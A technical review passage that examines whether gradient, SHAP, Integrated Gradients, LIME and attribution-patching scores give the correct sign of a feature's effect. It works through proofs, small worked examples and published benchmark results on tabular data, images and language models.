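The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) illustrates the idea of the proof. Its output rises to a peak at x = 1 and then falls at the same rate. Take x = 0.5 and a baseline of 1.5. The output is 0.5 at both points, so every complete method gives the feature a score of zero for both f and the reversed network −f. Yet a small increase in x raises f and lowers −f, as their derivatives of 1 and −1 correctly show. The full proof adjusts the model far from x so that the average output over the baselines produces any desired score, and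 uses linearity to extend the argument to models with many features.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not help a user who wants to know how the model behaves near her input. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both properties.

The result is also a worst-case one, so it does not imply that SHAP has the wrong sign for half of all real models. It does not apply if the user already knows enough about the model, for example that it is linear or monotonic.

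### A small-change guarantee for the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with Proposition 3.5, which is about detecting whether a feature matters near x. The task is to tell whether a model's output changes by at most δε/2 or by more than δε within distance δ of x. The proposition claims that, for every ε, there is a δ for which the gradient does this perfectly.

This claim is too strong as stated, because the proof chooses δ for one model at a time, and no single δ works for all differentiable models. For any δ, a model can be flat very close to x, with the same zero derivative there as a constant model, and then rise steeply before x + δ.

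The claim becomes true if the second derivatives of all the models stay below a common bound M. Then any δ up to ε/(2M) works, because the derivative is at most 3ε/4 in size for the insensitive models and larger than that for the sensitive ones.

Bounding the second derivative does not make the complete methods reliable when the baseline is far away. Let t be the change in the feature from x, and let the baseline be at t = D. The output 2εt(1 − t/D) is zero at both x and the baseline, so it gets the same score as a constant output of zero. But it changes by more than δε within δ of x if δ is less than D/2, and its second derivative, −4ε/D, is very small when D is large.

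### How often the signs disagree in a simple family

Proposition 3.10 replaces the worst case with an average over the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the sign of the derivative at x = 1 with the sign of any complete score there.

For n = 2, suppose the baselines have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The average output over the baselines is then 0.6a, so the score is

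(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1,

which is positive when a is above 2.5. The derivative at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The signs therefore disagree for every a between 0.5 and 2.5, which covers about 30 per cent of draws. With a = 1, for example, the score is −0.6, although raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11.

In this family, the sign of the score is almost no help in predicting whether the output rises or falls. A user who ignored the scores and always guessed that the output falls would be wrong for 31 per cent of draws.

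According to the proposition, the signs disagree for between 25 and 50 per cent of draws whenever the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 0.5 and 1. The proof also assumes that the baselines have mean 0, but the proposition omits this condition. Without it, the rate can fall below this range. With a mean of 0.7 and the same mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 0.3 and the signs disagree for only 8 per cent of draws.

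### What survives when the model is monotonic

Monotonicity removes much of the ambiguity if there is a single baseline. Suppose the output never falls as a feature increases. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with one baseline (the *baseline Shapley value*) then both give that feature a score of at least zero if its value is above the baseline, and at most zero if it is below. A user who knows the baseline can therefore work out the direction of the feature's effect from any non-zero score.

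With many baselines, comparing a feature with its mean may not be enough to predict the sign of its score. Let f(x) = x², with baselines spread evenly from 0 to 2. The mean of x is 1 and the average output is 1.33. At x = 1.1, the SHAP score is 1.21 − 1.33 = −0.12, although x is above its mean and raising it increases the output.

Chen examines which further properties the two single-baseline methods satisfy. Two of these properties involve a pair of features, one more serious than the other, such as longer and shorter payment delays.

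| Property of the scores when the model is monotonic | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that raises the output scores at least zero when the input is at or above the baseline | kept | kept |
| Raising such a feature never lowers its score | kept | can fail |
| With a zero baseline, if the more serious feature matters more at equal values, it scores at least as much there | kept | kept |
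| If the more serious feature always matters more, it scores at least as much per unit above the baseline | can fail | kept |

Chen shows how Integrated Gradients loses the second property with the function f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0). The two scores for x₁ are

x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)² for Integrated Gradients, and x₁x₂/(2(x₁ + x₂)) for baseline Shapley.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients scores for x₁ are both 0.25. If x₁ rises to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the baseline Shapley score rises to 0.375, but the Integrated Gradients score drops to 0.188 because the path from the baseline now passes through inputs where x₁ has less effect. The score still has the right sign, but someone tracking it over time could conclude that increasing x₁ had lowered the output.

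Baseline Shapley values can instead reverse the order of two features. With the output log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), an extra unit of x₁ always adds more than an extra unit of x₂. At x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1 with a zero baseline, the Shapley scores per unit are 0.67 for x₁ and 1.25 for x₂, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.80 and 0.72. If x₁ counts longer delays and x₂ counts shorter ones, borrowers could wrongly conclude from the Shapley scores that longer delays do less harm.

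A positive score from either method can also hide a fault in the model. Chen trained a small neural network on a public credit data set, without requiring monotonicity, and then added another payment 30 to 59 days overdue to one borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, when it should have risen. Both methods still gave that feature a positive score, and its baseline Shapley score even increased. Both methods compared the borrower with someone who had no overdue payments, so neither sign showed that the added one had lowered the predicted risk.

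### The same conflict in argumentation graphs

Potyka, Yin, Toni and other colleagues have since studied the question in models that represent reasoning as a graph of arguments. Each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, other arguments support or attack it, and a fixed rule computes its final strength. An argument's gradient score is the derivative of another argument's final strength with respect to the first argument's initial strength. A removal score measures the effect of deleting the first argument, and a Shapley score averages the effect of adding it to smaller versions of the graph.

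*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores in graphs without cycles, under five rules for computing strengths. The gradient was locally faithful under all five rules, while the Shapley score and two versions of the removal score were not locally faithful under any of them.

A variant of their opening example shows the signs coming apart. Argument e supports three others, which have no initial strength of their own. One of the three supports the conclusion and two attack it. If the conclusion has an initial strength of 0.5, its final strength is

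0.5 − 0.5e(1 − e),

where e is also the initial strength of argument e. At e = 0.6 this is 0.380, and strengthening e to 0.7 raises it to 0.395. The gradient score is 0.1. But removing e altogether would raise the conclusion to 0.5, so the removal score is −0.12, and the Shapley score works out at −0.09. The negative scores correctly show that the conclusion would be stronger without e, but they are wrong about strengthening e slightly.

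Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, extended the comparison to the gap between two conclusions. They subtract an argument's score for one conclusion from its score for the other. The gradient version remains locally faithful, while the removal and Shapley versions can violate local faithfulness. Their definition of local faithfulness is slightly weaker than Definition 1 because it also allows the gap to stay the same when the argument's strength changes. They still recommend removal scores for questions about deleting an argument, and Shapley scores when the scores must account for the whole gap.

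They also applied the gradient version to a neural network with a known bias. Using data on 5,278 defendants, they changed many African-American defendants' labels from low to medium risk or from medium to high, then trained the network on the altered data. For one defendant whom the network rated medium risk, the gradient score of race for the "medium" output was −0.0175, the smallest in magnitude of the eight features. For the gap between the "medium" and "low" outputs, it was 0.2764, the largest. The score for "medium" was probably small because the bias moved some defendants into that category and others out of it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Changing only the defendant's race switched the prediction from medium to low, which confirmed that race affected the prediction.

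### Testing the methods on logistic regression

Potyka and colleagues tested four methods on three data sets: medical measurements for predicting diabetes (8 features), image measurements for detecting forged banknotes (4) and measurements of cell nuclei for diagnosing breast cancer (30). The fourth method, SILO, uses a random forest to select training examples similar to the input, then fits a linear model to them.

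They first trained logistic regressions, whose weights give each feature's true direction and the order of the features' effects. For every test input, they calculated the rank correlation between the weights and each method's scores. They then trained neural networks with five hidden layers and compared each method's scores with the gradient scores instead, because these networks have no single weight for each feature. The table gives the average correlations.

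| Classifier and data set | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Logistic regression, banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Logistic regression, breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Neural network, banknotes | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
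| Neural network, breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

The gradient's perfect results are uninformative because the comparisons guarantee them. In a logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the weights, so both must rank the features in the same order. For the neural networks, Potyka and colleagues compare the gradient with itself, and they acknowledge that they lack an objective standard.

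The results for LIME and SILO are more informative, since both methods are also meant to estimate slopes. LIME came close to the gradient everywhere, although it relies on random samples. SILO did badly on the breast cancer data. In the scores that Potyka and colleagues report for one patient, SILO has the wrong sign for 10 of the 30 features, while LIME has it for only one, whose weight is almost zero. Many of these features, such as a nucleus's radius and perimeter, are closely related, which probably makes it hard for a regression on similar patients to separate their effects.

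Accurate SHAP scores should produce low correlations with the weights in this test. Suppose the features are spread symmetrically around their means. Then every input has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the mean, and in a linear model the two have opposite SHAP scores. Their correlations with the weights cancel, so the average is zero even if the software makes no errors. Real data are not perfectly symmetrical and σ is not linear, so small departures from zero are unsurprising. Potyka and colleagues instead conclude that SHAP does not capture the classifier's behaviour, and they point to its heavy use of sampling.

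For the same breast cancer patient, the SHAP score and the weight have opposite signs for 20 of the 30 features. The formula predicts this for a patient with many below-average measurements. A fairer test of SHAP's accuracy would compare its scores with exact Shapley values for the same classifier, but the experiment shows that people should not read SHAP signs as directions of change, even for one of the simplest classifiers in use.

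The gradient has a clearer advantage in speed. On a laptop, an explanation of a neural network took about 0.3 milliseconds with the gradient, 10 to 33 with LIME and 178 to 3,168 with SHAP.

### A test that does not use the gradient as its standard

Bilodeau and colleagues ran a fairer comparison because they checked every method against the model's own outputs. They used five tables of data, on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and shellfish, and three sets of small images. For each data set they trained 10 neural networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and set two tasks:

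- In the *recourse* task, the scores had to predict whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it.
- In the *spurious-feature* task, the size of the scores had to predict whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, varying more than it does for 80 per cent of comparable cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they too did no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues report these results as curves over many cut-off scores, so there is no single error rate to compare with the 30 per cent from the simple family of models.

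Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average input as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum. Its formula multiplies the average derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which may explain the difference. With the minimum baseline, this factor is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of the average derivative. With the average baseline, it reverses that sign for every feature below its mean.

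The formula that Bilodeau and colleagues give for LIME has no constant term β₀, so the coefficients must also account for the general level of the output. With their settings of λ = 1 and noise of variance 0.1, a feature with no effect would get a score of 0.48 at x = 1 if the model always output 1. If their software follows the formula, their LIME results may be worse than they would have been with a constant term.

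On the images, every method, including the gradient, performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are often simpler, so a derivative describes them over larger changes in the input. They found similar results when they varied the features by 1 to 50 per cent of their range. With smaller changes, rounding often left the output exactly the same. The gradient's guarantee may therefore hold for image pixels only over changes too small for this test to measure.

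## Gradient signs for text, images and language models

Both guarantees for gradient scoring assume that a feature can change by a small amount. A recorded blood pressure can, but a word can only be kept, deleted or replaced. Most tests of gradient scores on text and images also delete or replace part of the input, so they measure the effect of a large change.

### Replacing a word

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. The output is usually differentiable with respect to the embeddings, but very few of the possible embeddings belong to actual tokens. If a word has the embedding e and its replacement has e′, the first-order estimate of the effect on the output is

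(e′ − e)·g,

where g is the gradient at e. The sign of this estimate is right if e′ is close enough to e in a direction where the estimate isn't zero, but there may be no word that close.

For example, suppose a model estimates the probability that a one-word review expresses a strong opinion. Each embedding is a single number x, from −1 for the most hostile words to 1 for the most enthusiastic, and the output is σ(x²). The word "poor" has x = −0.5, where the derivative of the output with respect to x is −0.246.

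| Replacement for "poor" | Change in x | Estimated change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", at −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.025 | −0.022 |
| "fine", at 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.172 | −0.052 |
| "superb", at 1 | 1.5 | −0.369 | +0.169 |

The negative sign is right for any change smaller than 1, and "superb" is further away than that.

Another difficulty with real embeddings is that a word has one derivative for each number in its embedding, and these derivatives can have different signs. To get a single score, researchers often use the length of the gradient, which is never negative, or gradient times input, e·g, which can be positive or negative. Gradient times input compares the word's embedding with the zero vector, which usually doesn't correspond to any word. Definition 1 does not apply to either score, because a word is not a quantity that can be increased.

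### Whether discrete data explain the noise

Potyka and colleagues argue that gradient scores are noisy in language and vision because the data are discrete. They suggest LIME as a natural extension of gradient scoring for such data.

The argument works well for the word "poor", because its derivative is correct and misleads only someone who uses it to predict the effect of a distant replacement. It is less convincing for images. Pixel values are whole numbers, but one step on a scale of 256 grey levels is a small change, and large jumps occur mainly when an experimenter masks whole pixels or patches. Bilodeau and colleagues varied pixels by up to a tenth of their range, and the gradient still performed close to guessing. Gradients can also change over tiny distances in continuous data, as Lee and colleagues found with speech recordings.

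A better explanation is that the derivative changes too much over the step, which can also happen with continuous features.

### Checking the sign by replacing a feature

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, pointed out that the usual tests of explanations check whether large scores go with large effects but ignore the sign. Their *faithfulness violation test* has three steps:

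1. Find the feature whose score is largest in absolute value.
2. Replace that feature and run the model again.
3. Count a violation if the model's confidence in its original prediction rises although the score was positive, or falls although the score was negative.

The test covered nine explanation methods on six tasks, from classifying reviews to answering questions about pictures. The results were averaged over three kinds of replacement: cutting the feature out, blocking the model's attention to it, and putting a neutral mask in its place.

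Many researchers at the time used *attention weights* as explanations. These weights determine how much each word or image region contributes when the model combines information, and they are never negative. Liu and colleagues compared them with versions that include the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
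|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The second row gives the clearest evidence about signs. The text models have one attention weight per word, so multiplying the weights by plus or minus 1 should leave the largest score on the same word. The drop from 31 to 16 per cent on the Yelp reviews therefore comes from the sign alone.

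The very low figures in the last row are partly due to the choice of test. Attention times gradient is the first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the attention weight became zero, and one of the test's three replacements sets that weight to zero. The test also checks only the feature with the largest score, where a wrong sign is probably least likely.

Integrated Gradients had a violation rate of 4 per cent on one model that answers questions about pictures and 23 per cent on one text model. For almost every method, violations became more common as the researchers added layers. The nine methods tested did not include the plain gradient, so the test does not directly measure its signs.

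Like other deletion tests, this one can lower the model's confidence simply because the altered text is unusual. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes how the researchers removed this problem by masking random words while they trained RoBERTa, a language model, for each task. This did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary text. They then masked the highest-scoring words first, recomputing the scores as they went, and compared how much performance fell with how much it fell when they masked random words.

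The table gives their results on film reviews, as the area between the two performance curves. A negative number means that choosing words by their scores worked worse than choosing them at random. *Leave-one-out* masks each word in turn and uses the resulting change in output as the score.

| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
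| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |

Signs should help in this test, because masking only the words that support a prediction can push the model towards the opposite one. Using signs more than doubled the result for Integrated Gradients and tripled it for leave-one-out, but made gradient times input worse than random. On a question-answering task, signs also lowered the result for gradient times input, from 27.3 to 19.7.

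The signs of gradient times input therefore predicted the effect of masking a word poorly. This may be partly because the score estimates the effect of moving the word's embedding to zero, while the mask has its own embedding. Leave-one-out has an obvious advantage because it measures the effect of masking directly.

### Retraining and negative scores

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on them. *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted pixels were important and the explanation counts as good. Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR in 2019, found that many popular methods did no better than random scores.

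*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces part of this result to the treatment of signs. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and a new model can learn from them. In one photograph of a kite, many of these pixels were on the kite and still showed its shape after ROAR had deleted 90 per cent of the image.

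A negative score on the kite can be correct, because a pixel can raise the logit for "kite" and still lower its probability. ROAR can therefore penalise a method for getting this sign right.

Cai and colleagues reversed the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, so that a good explanation preserves accuracy. To save time, they retrained only the model's final layer. They also ran a version that deletes pixels in order of absolute score. The table gives the area between the accuracy curves from these two tests. This area should be about zero for random scores.

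| Model and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients now does well on every model except the last, but the plain gradient still performs close to random on all but the simplest model. The sign problem in ROAR therefore cannot explain the plain gradient's poor results.

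These results don't show that the gradient's signs are wrong. The tests measure which pixels are necessary for the model's prediction, and they replace deleted pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. For a dark ball on a bright background, the pixels with the highest derivatives may lie outside the ball, so keeping them would preserve little of the object.

### Different ways of altering text

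Liu and colleagues averaged over three kinds of replacement, which hides any differences between their results. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports results for two kinds separately, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty kept the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then compared how much of the original prediction remained with the result of keeping each of 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did.

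The result could reverse depending on whether text was deleted or replaced. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2's attention scores had a win rate of 86 per cent with deletion and 43 per cent with replacement. On long film reviews, they did better with replacement, at 92 per cent, than with deletion, at 71 per cent. This may be because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

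With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, English task and method had win rates below 50 per cent. Fourteen of these used the gradient, half of all gradient combinations. But only two of the 18 were below 40 per cent, and several were so close to 50 that they may not differ from chance. In the clearest failures, the gradient ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence above "gorgeous".

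The gradient also had the best result in the English tests, with win rates of 97 per cent for deletion and 90 per cent for replacement on Llama 3.1. Win rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. On the sentence task, GPT-2's gradient scores had win rates of 15, 24 and 69 per cent with three different prompts.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the scores pick out a sufficient set of tokens, so their results do not show how often the signs are right. The results do show that a conclusion based on one kind of replacement may not hold for another, which could also be true of a sign test like the one by Liu and colleagues.

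### Attribution patching

Researchers also commonly use gradients to study the inside of language models. To find which components produce a behaviour, they run a model on two similar prompts that differ, for example, in the names they contain. In *activation patching*, they replace one component's activation (the numbers it computes) on one prompt with its activation on the other, and measure how the output changes. The output measured is often the difference between the logits of two possible answers. This method needs a separate run for every component, and a large model can have tens of thousands of components in each layer.

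*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from one backward pass. Each estimate is g·δ, where δ is the change in a component's activation and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is the same first-order estimate as for replacing a word, and it can have the wrong sign for the same reason.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion. Its leading term is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian matrix. They divide the size of this term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

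|δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate. If terms above second order are negligible, the estimate can have the wrong sign only when the score is above 1 and the second-order term has the opposite sign. For the change from "poor" to "superb", the estimate is −0.369 and the second-order term is 0.519, so the score is 1.41. Their sum is 0.150, which has the correct sign.

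Activations vary continuously, unlike words, so discreteness alone cannot explain these errors. Shrinking the patch would reduce the leading error in proportion to the square of the patch's size, but researchers usually want to know the effect of the whole patch.

Computing the second-order term for a component takes about three times as long as one backward pass, so Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with high reliability scores. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Corrections based only on the component's own curvature missed most of the error, which arises in the later layers, and were worse than no correction.

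*AtP* (2024) had already identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components:

- *Saturated attention*: when nearly all of a head's attention is on one token, its attention weights barely respond to small changes. The derivative is then close to zero, although a full patch might move the attention elsewhere.
- *Cancellation*: a component can have large positive and negative effects that almost cancel in the gradient, so that its estimate is close to zero.

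The paper's improved method recomputes the attention weights exactly in the first case and randomly drops parts of the backward pass in the second. Even without these changes, attribution patching did better than all the other approximations the paper tested.

Wrong signs also occur in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for changes to the directions in an instruction, but the measured effect was negative. Across all comparisons for this model, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.09. The paper concludes that how reliable attribution patching is depends on the model.

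The errors have some regularity. In a test on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. They also found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. This matters most for small effects, because the error can reverse the sign of the estimate. If most estimates are too low by 0.02, a component with a true effect of 0.01 gets an estimate of −0.01.

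They therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same computing time measuring the components with the largest estimates. They report the size of the errors but not how many signs the correction fixed.

### Direction and importance in 116 features

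In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested size and sign separately. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than the original activations.

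The experiment used GPT-2 Small and film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a *probe*, here a logistic regression, to predict from the features whether a review is positive, and computed attribution scores for the probe. To measure each feature's actual effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives rank correlations over the 116 features that had a non-zero probe weight and were active in at least 5 per cent of reviews.

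| Score | Size of score and size of effect | Signed score and signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The first three methods share a row because they give identical scores for a linear probe. Gradient times input here means the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from a baseline. The second row contains the plain gradient, because the gradient of a linear probe is its list of weights. The plain gradient is the score that tracked direction, so the table is not evidence that gradients track only importance.

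The near-zero correlation for the other methods follows from the design. Their score for a feature is

weight × (average activation in 2,000 reviews − average activation in 100 other reviews).

Both groups of reviews are random samples from the same data set, so the difference in brackets is mostly due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 and average activations of 1.02 and 1.05 in the two groups. Its score is −0.015, but with a different sample of 100 reviews the second average might be 0.99, and the score would be +0.015. Multiplying the weights by differences with nearly random signs destroys the weights' information about direction, regardless of what happens inside GPT-2.

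The correlation of 0.256 for importance may also arise because these chance differences tend to be larger for features whose activations vary more, and the experiment gave larger increases to features with higher typical activations.

SHAP scores for individual reviews matched the direction of effects better than averaged scores did. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time, the correlation between signed scores and effects was 0.144 for the individual scores and −0.311 for the averaged ones. This makes sense because a feature that is usually zero is probably above its average when active, so its SHAP score has the same sign as its weight.

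The rank correlation of 0.410 for the probe weights is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test gradient scoring. The weights are derivatives of the probe, while the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's output, so a weight could describe the probe perfectly and still have the wrong sign for GPT-2. A direct test would differentiate the difference between the two logits with respect to each feature, as attribution patching does, but the study did not include this method. A rank correlation also does not give the percentage of correct signs.

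The result comes from one layer of a small model on one task. In ten random draws of 20 features, the probe weights had an average correlation of 0.320 with the direction of the effect, but none of the individual results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again failed to track direction when applied to a non-linear probe. The study reported only an unsigned measure of the plain gradient for that probe, so the gradient's signs remain untested there.
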